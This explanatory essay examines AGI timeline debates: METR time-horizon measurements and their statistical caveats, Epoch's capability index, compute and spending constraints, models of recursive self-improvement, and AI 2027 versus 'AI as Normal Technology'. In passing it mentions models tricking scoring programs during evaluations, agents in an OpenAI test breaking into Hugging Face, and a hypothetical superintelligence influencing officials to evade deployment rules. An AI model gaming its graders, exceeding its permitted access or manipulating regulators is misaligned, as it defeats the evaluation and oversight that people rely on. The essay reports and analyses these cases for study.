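Another problem for the theorem is that a program needs only to beat random guessing by a small margin, and language models already choose plausible human replies far more often than chance. No single example refutes the theorem, because it is about how the computation required grows with the size of the problem. But the models' success suggests that the difficulty lies in contrived distributions rather than in human conversation. Even a valid proof would not settle whether AI is dangerous, because a system could do nearly all human cognitive work, or take control from people,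 without behaving much like a human.

### Three different claims

Skeptics often move between three claims: present methods will not reach AGI, no method will reach it soon, and no method ever will. Evidence for one claim does not carry over to the others.

The claim about present methods has the most support. LeCun and Marcus hold versions of it, as did ARC Prize at the end of 2025. But it has become harder to test because the methods keep changing. LeCun's error formula describes a model that writes an answer from start to finish without going back to revise it. The leading systems of 2026 keep notes, run programs, check results and try again. Anyone who counts those additions as new ideas can say the old methods failed, but must also accept that the laboratories have been finding new ones.

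Few arguments support the claim that no method will ever produce general intelligence. The Ingenia Theorem comes closest, but even if sound, it would rule out only learning from examples of human behavior. Human brains are physical systems that have general intelligence, so at least one physical process can produce it. Jordan's dismissal of superintelligence as science fiction expresses strong doubt but doesn't prove that superintelligence is impossible.

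The skeptics' case about existential risk depends on the claim that no method will reach AGI soon, because only a long delay would give engineers the time skeptics expect them to have. None of the technical arguments establishes this, since a missing idea may take fifty years to find or may already be in a draft paper. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead defend long timescales by arguing that new technology spreads slowly through society. LeCun expects his own research on world models to succeed where language models fail. If he is right about both, AMI Labs could bring general intelligence closer.

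## How fast are AI capabilities improving, and how far can the trend be trusted?

Concerned researchers answer the skeptics' technical arguments with measurements of how quickly AI is improving. The best known come from METR, a non-profit that estimates the length of the tasks AI systems can complete. In March 2023 the best model could complete software tasks that take a skilled person a few minutes, and by the autumn of 2026 the best model could complete ones that take about a working week. Few critics deny that AI has improved, but many doubt that METR's tests resemble real work or that the growth can last.

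### How METR measures a time horizon

AI agents often have the skill for each step of a job but fail to complete enough steps in a row. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gives this as the reason for ranking tasks by length. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time.

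The current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* describes one of the longest tasks, which is to write software that matches payments across time zones and currencies without processing any payment twice. Human experts spent an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes on it.

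METR gets these times by paying skilled professionals to attempt the tasks as fast as they can. The professionals average about five years' experience and generally work from the same instructions as the AI, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one, two and four hours average to two hours. Some tasks had too few successful attempts for this. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that 29% of the tasks have no valid human time and that METR uses an expert's figure for those.

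The model then attempts each task six times, using software that lets it run programs and other tools. Reviewers look for runs in which it tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work. Finally, METR fits a curve to the model's results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human, in minutes. A more able model has a higher α, and β sets how steeply success falls each time the task doubles in length. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. A model with α = 6 and β = 1 would have a horizon of 64 minutes. It would succeed at 73% of attempts on 32-minute tasks and 27% on 128-minute tasks.

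A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours, not to how long an AI works alone, as people often assume. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than a person. Their chance of success also varies from task to task rather than being 50% on each one. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, since somebody who already knew the code would often be much quicker.

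### From minutes to a working week

METR (2026) re-estimated its series with the larger suite in January and added Claude Mythos Preview in May. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the figures for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
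| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | |

The January values are slightly too high for recent models. In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered those values by up to 20%, according to its note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. This reduction is small compared with the rise in time horizons from minutes to hours.

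METR reported only "at least 16 hours" because it was running out of tasks long enough to measure more. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) gives results from a new suite of much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models including GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

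A 40-hour week is 7.5 times Opus 4.5's horizon, or 2.9 doublings. Astra came out a little over nine months after Opus 4.5, so the horizon doubled once every 97 days. This figure is rough because "about a week" is imprecise and the two models were tested on different tasks.

### Extrapolating to a month of work

A working month is about 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes. That is about 31 times the 320 minutes METR measured for Opus 4.5, so reaching it would take about five doublings. The date depends on how long each doubling takes, and METR's estimate of the doubling time depends on which years it fits.

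| First year in the fit | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time from 320 minutes to 167 hours | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | about 980 days | mid-2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | about 650 days | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | about 440 days | February 2027 |

The same measurements therefore give dates almost a year and a half apart. Opus 4.5's confidence interval, 170 to 729 minutes, matters less. With a doubling time of 89 days, starting from the low end instead of the high end delays the date by about six months.

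Each starting year is defensible. A longer series is less sensitive to a few unusual models, but its early points are systems such as GPT-2, which are very different from today's agents. A shorter series describes current methods better but has few points. Changing the tasks also changes the slope. When METR moved to the larger suite, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. As a result, the doubling time for the trend since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89. Poleg, who keeps a public dashboard of such series, gives doubling times of 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023, based on a later METR results file covering 26 models.

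*The Customer Is the Builder*, a 2026 paper on the software business, runs the same kind of projection for a workday, a workweek, a workmonth and a workyear. It resamples the models 10,000 times to get a range of dates, but the range reflects only the choice of models, not uncertainty about METR's choice of tasks. The paper presents its dates as what would happen if the trend continued, not as a forecast.

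The data do not guarantee that the trend will continue. METR found that an exponential curve fits much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. It did not use an S-shaped curve because it had seen no slowing. But the lower half of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so the data so far cannot be used to predict when growth will slow.

Even on the slowest fitted trend, AI will by 2028 complete software tasks that take a month of work. Skeptics who think general intelligence is decades away therefore have to argue either that growth will slow soon or that long software tasks are a poor guide to general intelligence.

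### Two other measures of progress

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its statistical method is related to the one examiners use to compare pupils who took different exams. It estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, so a model can get a score without taking every test. GPT-4 scored 125.8, GPT-5 scored 150, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimates that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before.

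A model with 160 points on the index is better than one with 150, but the scores don't show how much more work it can do. Forecasters have tried to convert points into hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam writes that, among the models METR tested, the time horizon at 80% success doubled with about every five points. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months, close to METR's own recent rate. This match is only partly independent support for that rate, because the conversion comes from METR's data.

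Progress inside a company can be ahead of what the public sees. In November 2026, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The speedup is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI). Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

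FrontierMath Tier 4, also from Epoch, is a set of research-level mathematics problems. The best model solved about 5% of them when the set launched in July 2025. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%.

The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch corrected errors in 42% of the problems across all of FrontierMath, and Tier 4 went from 50 problems to 43. Wrong answer keys may have caused some correct solutions to be marked wrong in 2025, but errors in fewer than half the problems cannot explain a rise of more than 90 percentage points. The test is no longer a useful measure because a better model has almost nothing left to gain on it, and the same is true of the ARC-AGI-3 games.

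All these measures favor work that a computer can check. Epoch AI found acceleration on three metrics that mostly cover programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have accelerated as much in other kinds of work. Developers train models on programming and mathematics by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards correct answers. So the measures show similar trends partly because they test the same kind of ability.

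### Too few long tasks

To measure a model, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. By 2026, tasks that models couldn't do had become scarce. Time Horizon 1.1 doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more, but only to 31. METR had measured human completion times for just five of those and relied on estimates for the rest.

This explains the wide interval for Opus 4.6, from 5 hours to 66. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little basis for setting an upper limit. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate was double that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which was only two months older. Lee points out that nobody could tell whether the jump reflected faster progress or statistical noise.

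The problem got worse with later models. In June 2026, METR obtained three incompatible values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider the results robust. METR warns on its page that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable on the old suite. These readings can't support a skeptic's claim that progress stalled in the spring of 2026 or a concerned researcher's claim that it sped up.

The November suite should help, but timing a person on a week-long task costs a week of a professional's wages per attempt, and many attempts fail. As tasks get longer, METR will have to rely more on estimates of how long people would take.

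### Does human time measure difficulty?

Marcus said METR's graph was careful work based on "a flawed premise", that the time a task takes a person shows how hard it is for a machine. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, mentions clear counterexamples, including simple spatial puzzles that people solve quickly but AI finds hard, and tasks that AI does quickly but would take people an extremely long time. Moravec noticed the same mismatch in the 1980s.

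How well the time a task takes people predicts AI success varies by field. It predicts success well on METR's software tasks. METR found only a weak relationship on questions about videos, and other researchers found a weak one across a broad range of economically useful tasks, as Nguyen and Fithian recount. Marcus's objection is therefore strong against reading the graph as a record of general intelligence, but weak against reading it as a record of software skill.

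Nguyen and Fithian also checked whether each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. METR's formula assumes that going from 3 minutes to 30 is as big a step as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both multiply the length by ten. They replaced the logarithm of task length (log₂ t) in the formula with a flexible curve fitted to data from 228 tasks and 26 models. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI, and close to a straight line elsewhere. A slightly better model can therefore go from handling 2-minute tasks to handling 30-minute ones. Their version predicted results on tasks not used to fit it better than METR's formula did, on all twelve measures they tried.

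This casts some doubt on the 89-day figure. GPT-4o, an important 2024 model, had a horizon of about six minutes, which is inside the flat stretch, so a fit that begins in 2024 includes some growth that came easily. But growth is still rapid above that stretch. The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 for Opus 4.5, both well above the flat stretch. That is 2.4 doublings in nine months, or one every 113 days.

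Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth so far, but they warn that the relationship might change again for tasks longer than the roughly 30 hours the old suite covers. If week-long and month-long tasks are about equally hard for AI, the horizon could jump from a week to a month. If month-long tasks require an ability that shorter tasks never test, the horizon could stall at a week.

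### Half the time is not reliable

A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs, so METR also publishes an 80% time horizon, which is much shorter. For GPT-5, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. On the same original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%.

Ord's half-life model offers a simple prediction to compare with these numbers. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal error in every minute of a task, as LeCun assumed it has for every token. Its chance of finishing a task of length t is then

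p = e^(−λt)

where λ is the error rate. The 50% horizon is ln 2 / λ, or 0.693/λ, and the 80% horizon is −ln 0.8 / λ, or 0.223/λ. The second is about a third of the first whatever the error rate.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon at a constant error rate | 80% horizon as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |

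Opus 4.5's measured 80% horizon is less than a tenth of its 50% horizon. It failed more short tasks than its results on long tasks would predict if its error rate were constant. One explanation is that failure depends heavily on the particular task. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases, a model's repeated attempts at the same task either all succeeded or all failed. If attempts were independent and followed METR's fitted curve, the figure would be about 60%. Retrying a failed task often doesn't help, because the agent lacks something the task requires.

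The gap pushes back the date for reliable work. The 80% horizon must double 8.5 times to grow from 27 minutes to 167 hours, while the 50% horizon needs five doublings to get there. At 89 days per doubling, the 50% horizon would reach 167 hours in February 2027 and the 80% horizon at the end of that year. METR reports that the two horizons grow at similar rates, so requiring more reliability delays the date by months or a few years but does not change the direction of the trend. Naam reports that the 80% horizon had already reached 4 hours by early 2026, with Mythos Preview.

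Some uses of AI require more reliability than others. A company that wants to replace its accountants needs a system that almost never fails, but someone using AI to break into computers can try many targets and needs to succeed only once.

### Tests and real work

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the graph is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers or threaten humanity. He objects that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people and used artificial tasks. METR concedes much of the second point. Its tasks are scored automatically, involve no other people or agents, seldom limit resources and rarely penalize a single mistake. Agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and their performance fell substantially when reviewers judged the whole result instead of using an automatic score.

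The complaint about the human testers is less serious than Witkin suggests. If the testers took twice as long as typical experts on every task, correcting for this would halve every horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged. The trend would be wrong only if the error varied with task length. METR has few human times for its longest tasks, so that remains possible.

Data from inside AI companies better shows how agents perform on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In October, the agents still failed more than half the time on tasks of a few hours, while the best models on METR's suite had a time horizon of about a week. Success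 also varied by type of work, with agents completing 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

Naam's case against the graphs rests mainly on this gap. He calculates that, after correcting for vague instructions and broken tools, the 80% horizon on real tasks is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates that convert the Epoch index into METR hours are 41 times as high for Google and 33 times as high for OpenAI. Some difference is expected, because METR times people who are new to a project, and an experienced colleague may be up to ten times faster. The most likely explanation for the rest is that real work is messy.

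If the gap stayed fixed at a factor of 33, it would only cause a delay, because 33 is about five doublings, which take 15 months at METR's fastest rate and under three years at its slowest. Naam accepts this arithmetic but argues that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts.

OpenAI's success rates on longer tasks give a different impression. In October its agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, compared with 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March. The length of task they could do at a 23% success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months. At METR's slowest rate, that length would double 1.1 times over the same period, and at its fastest, 2.4 times. Both impressions may be right, since agents may be learning to finish long tasks occasionally while still failing one short task in five because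 of poor instructions. The mix of tasks may also have changed, because researchers choose which tasks to give the agents.

METR tested models' judgment directly in its November report. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account by MIT Technology Review, one task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised.

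These are only two tasks tested at one point in time, so we can't tell from them whether the weakness is shrinking. Still, they identify the part of the trend that the camps most need to debate. If judgment improves more slowly than coding, AI could do month-long programming jobs in 2027 and still need people to decide which ones are worth doing.

### Can the inputs keep growing?

Part of the progress so far comes from spending. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion the year before, according to Tom's Hardware (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Four more years of growth at that rate would bring the total to $7 trillion in 2030, more than a fifth of the annual output of the United States. Investors might pay for one or two more years of such growth, but they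 cannot pay for many.

Electricity is a second constraint. In September 2026 Epoch ranked Colossus 2 as the largest AI data center in operation, at about 946 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. A site ten times as big would need about ten reactors' worth of power, and power plants and transmission lines take years to build.

Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", as quoted in a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum thread on his series about AI and compute. One reason to expect this is that developers could increase reinforcement learning very fast while it was a small part of their training computation, but they cannot repeat that once it is a large part. If a company devotes 1% of its training computation to reinforcement learning, multiplying that amount by 50 raises the total by only about half. Multiplying it by 50 again makes the new total about 17 times as large.

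Progress can also come from using the same chips better. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's recent speedup, according to The Indian Express. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Both findings can be true because a company also spends on staff, data and experiments. If Imas and Garicano are right, though, the speedup is more vulnerable to a funding shortage than METR's finding alone suggests.

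In late November 2026, OpenAI published perplexity scores for its base models, before any reinforcement learning, and these bear on Ord's forecast. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that it hardly changed over the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved a great deal up to GPT-6.2. On his reading, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training, including the kind of reinforcement learning that is now getting expensive. The improvement in base models since then would give developers another source of gains, but Ord suspects that the pattern is an artifact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of unseen text.

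A slowdown would delay distant milestones much more than near ones. Suppose Astra's horizon was 40 hours at its release in September 2026 and doubles every 110 days, the rate Faisal reports. It would then reach a working month in April 2027 and a working year, 2,000 hours, in May 2028. If the pace halved on the first day of 2027, the horizon would reach a month in August 2027, four months later, but wouldn't reach a year until the autumn of 2029.

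## Would AI that does AI research lead quickly to superintelligence?

Forecasts that extend the trend in time horizons assume that AI research keeps its usual pace. If AI systems did the research, the pace could rise, and progress that skeptics expect to take decades could take a few years. In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, quotes the passage in "From AGI to Superintelligence", chapter II of *Situational Awareness*. He expects hundreds of millions of AGIs to do a decade's work on algorithms in a year or less.

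Good's argument establishes less than he claimed. Even if each machine designs a better successor, progress will slow down if each improvement takes longer to find than the last. The outcome depends on whether the machines get better at research faster than the research gets harder.

### A model of the loop

Let A stand for AI's capability and R for all the research effort so far, and suppose that

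A = R^r

The exponent r is the number of times capability doubles when accumulated research doubles once. If r is 2, doubling the research quadruples capability. If r is 0.7, doubling the research multiplies capability by about 1.6.

If AI does all the research, at a speed equal to its capability, then dR/dt = A. A doubles when R grows by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. But AI works twice as fast as it did during the previous doubling, so each doubling lasts 2^(1/r)/2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

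| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling, if the first takes a year | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 14 years | 53 years |
| 1 | the same | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 4 months | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 16 days | 3.3 years |

Ten doublings multiply capability by about a thousand. When r is 2, the doublings shorten so quickly that capability becomes infinite after 3.4 years. Real capability can't become infinite, so we can use the model to judge whether growth accelerates but not where it stops.

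*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves "intelligence explosion" for this mathematical case and uses "self-sustaining acceleration" for growth that speeds up without extra people or chips from outside. Concerned researchers usually mean something looser by "explosion", such as several years of progress in a few months.

### How large is r?

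Cunningham and eight other economists estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency means how little computing power it takes to reach a given capability. They use an estimate that it triples every year, so training a model to match last year's takes a third of the computing power. They also take research effort, which combines staff and computing power for experiments, to have tripled each year. If both triple, r is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1, the border between speeding up and slowing down.

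Cunningham and colleagues list other researchers' estimates of algorithmic progress, which give very different values of r if research effort still triples each year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times (small models) | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times (models at the frontier) | 0.8 |
| 3 times | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| 10 times | 2.1 |

The published evidence therefore cannot show whether r is above or below 1. The value of r may also change, because the easy discoveries in a field can run out or new ones can become possible.

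### When computing power runs short

Researchers test ideas by training AI models, which takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. A million AI systems doing research on the same shared chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

To include this, suppose research speed is A^a × E^(1 − a), where E is the computing power available for experiments and a, between 0 and 1, is the weight of AI's own work. If E stays fixed, each doubling of capability takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the last.

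| r | Computing power doesn't matter (a = 1) | Equal weights (a = 0.5) | Only computing power matters (a = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 1.90 | 2.69 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 1.26 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.41 |

With equal weights, even an r of 2 only keeps growth steady. Nobody knows the real value of a. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to measure how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, but their results were inconclusive. A better researcher wastes fewer experiments and may learn as much from smaller ones. But algorithms have improved faster for large models than for small ones, which suggests that some improvements help only large models. An AI that discovered such an improvement would still have to wait for enough chips to use it.

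But E is not fixed, because the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year and better AI earns money that pays for more chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add this economic loop to the one inside research. In their simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere in the economy lead to a singularity, or infinite growth, within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough, but skeptics doubt that it will.

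### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who expect an intelligence explosion assume rapid, sustained growth without enough evidence. He thinks such an extraordinary prediction needs very strong support. He also argues that good ideas become harder to find, that one slow step can hold up a whole process, that physical limits end every run of exponential growth, and that large increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in performance.

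One of his examples of ideas becoming harder to find is the computer chip. The industry needed about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971 to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years. But r was still high, at about 5, because the number of transistors doubled about 21 times in that period while research effort doubled only about four times. Progress did not explode, because chips could not do the research. This value of r doesn't carry over to AI, but the example shows that research can get much harder and still produce enough progress to sustain a loop.

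The objection that the gains are modest depends on the unit of measurement. A tenfold increase in effective computing power (chips multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) adds about 15 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which looks like a modest, linear gain. But by Naam's conversion, 15 points make the 80% time horizon eight times as long. The loop depends on how much more research the better model does, which neither scale measures.

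Thorstad's argument about the burden of proof is stronger. A model in which r and a are both unknown is poor evidence that an intelligence explosion will happen. But governments prepare for wars and epidemics they think unlikely, and they could prepare for an explosion without proof that it is coming.

### *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology"

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and their co-authors at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, the best-known account of an intelligence explosion. The scenario describes month by month how a company builds AI that programs better than its best engineers and puts many copies to work on AI research. Those copies help build an AI that can do all the research, which then builds superintelligence. Web Directions' notes to an interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander, also titled *AI 2027*, give their dates as 2027 for AGI and 2028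 for superintelligence, with AI speeding up algorithmic progress by 5 to 1,000 times.

Suppose people working without AI would need five years to get from superhuman programmers to an AI that can do all AI research. A fivefold speedup would cut that to one year. If the speedup rose steadily from 5 to 25 times along the way, it would take about six months. The forecast dates are therefore very sensitive to the assumed speedups.

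Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published "AI as Normal Technology" in the same month. They argue that developers of AI for difficult real-world work have to learn from using it in the real world, and that better design in the laboratory cannot replace that experience. Their main example is the self-driving car. Each improvement let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for improving them further. AlphaZero went through a similar loop when it learned chess by playing itself, which took a few hours. The cars took more than two decades because safety limited how much each round of testing could expand. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similarly slow progress in medicine and economic policy, where learning something new means experimenting on people.

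They also doubt that more research produces proportionally more progress. Johan Chu and James Evans studied more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more papers. Millions of AIs doing research could make this worse. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI development already relies heavily on AI, and they expect AI's share of the work to rise gradually.

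In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* team replies that self-driving cars took decades because present AI needs far more data than people do; teenagers learn to drive in a few months. AI researchers could reduce that need, just as they could improve anything else. The team also thinks that the boldest users of a technology set its pace. Hospitals were slow to trust software that predicts sepsis, but in July 2025 X released an untested update to its chatbot Grok, took the bot down after it called itself "MechaHitler", and soon restored it. In the team's view, the users who matter most to an intelligence explosion are the AI companies, which face little regulation and adopt their own models at once. The team accepts that change will be gradual but argues that it could still be extremely fast.

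Narayanan and Kapoor say their case would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, and a system that stays in a laboratory changes little. The *AI 2027* team replies that a superintelligence could help its owners get around obstacles to deployment, for instance by influencing the officials who enforce the rules.

The teenager example is a good answer to doubts about how fast AI can learn, but proving that an AI is safe can still take a long time. On American roads, roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is at least as safe as human drivers, its makers need about 300 million miles without a death, however fast the software learned. Real-world testing of this kind will slow AI down wherever customers or regulators insist on evidence.

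However, an AI company does not need 300 million miles of driving to find out whether a new training method works. The claim that risk comes mainly from deployment also looks weaker since July 2026, when agents in an internal OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest how each side could be partly right. They separate narrow capabilities, which improve algorithms, from broad ones, which do useful work in the economy. Only the narrow kind feeds back into AI research. Progress could therefore explode in programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check, while medicine and management improve at an ordinary speed. That would support much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about the economy, but breaking into computers would be among the skills that improve rapidly.

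### What AI companies report

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, held a workshop in July 2025 on AI's growing role in AI research. According to the workshop's report, some observers see this growing role as a step towards fully automated research, while others see it as an ordinary extension of the software tools that engineers have always used. The phrase "recursive self-improvement" makes the disagreement harder to follow because people use it differently. According to a July 2026 note from METR, some apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only to research that needs no humans or to growth faster than exponential.

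Anthropic's figures from September 2026 are the most detailed. The company grades its research on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human involved). At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work in August, but did not reach AL5 in any area measured.

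Anthropic produced these numbers itself, using its own models to do the rating from Slack messages and other internal records. The company acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Most of the other evidence also comes from the companies or from their staff's impressions.

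| Measure | Result | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" | under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic |
| Speedup that Anthropic's researchers report | about 4 times | Anthropic's survey of its own staff |
| Speedup that technical workers report | 1.4 to 2 times | METR's survey |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing that runs coding agents | up 100 times in the six months to July 2026 | OpenAI |
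| Daily AI spending of OpenAI's median researcher | near $0 in February 2026, about $600 in late August | OpenAI |
| Pace of progress on Anthropic's own capability index | 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | METR, using Anthropic's data |

The spending figure comes from an OpenAI chart that Willison (2026), a software developer, describes on his blog. He guesses that the steep climb began in late July because staff had gained access to GPT-6 Astra. Spending is harder to exaggerate than a feeling of working faster, but it measures researchers' use of AI rather than their discoveries.

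AI doing a large share of the work also does not mean an equally large speedup. If AI did 26% of the work in no time and people did the rest at their old speed, projects would take 74% as long as before, a speedup of only 1.35 times. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic already faces this limit, because Claude writes code faster than people can review it. AI help with the other 74% would increase the speedup, but nobody outside the company can check by how much.

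Measurements of overall pace avoid this problem. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. METR's later estimate is roughly consistent with this, although its margin of error does not rule out a doubling. Even a confirmed doubling would not show that AI caused it, because Anthropic's spending was also rising steeply.

### Is the loop strong enough?

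Cunningham and colleagues combine such figures into a test. Growth accelerates by itself if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

r × 6.5 × g > 1

The 6.5 is the number of points the Epoch index gains when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of 2.7, and g is the fraction by which research effort rises with each extra point. If r is 1, g has to exceed 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if the newer model raised its research productivity by more than 15%.

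To estimate g, the economists compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. In early 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped engineers up at all. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. That is a compound gain of 9% per point, which makes the product about 0.6. The economists conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration. Reaching the threshold over those 16 points would have required AI to make Anthropic's researchers roughly ten times as productive.

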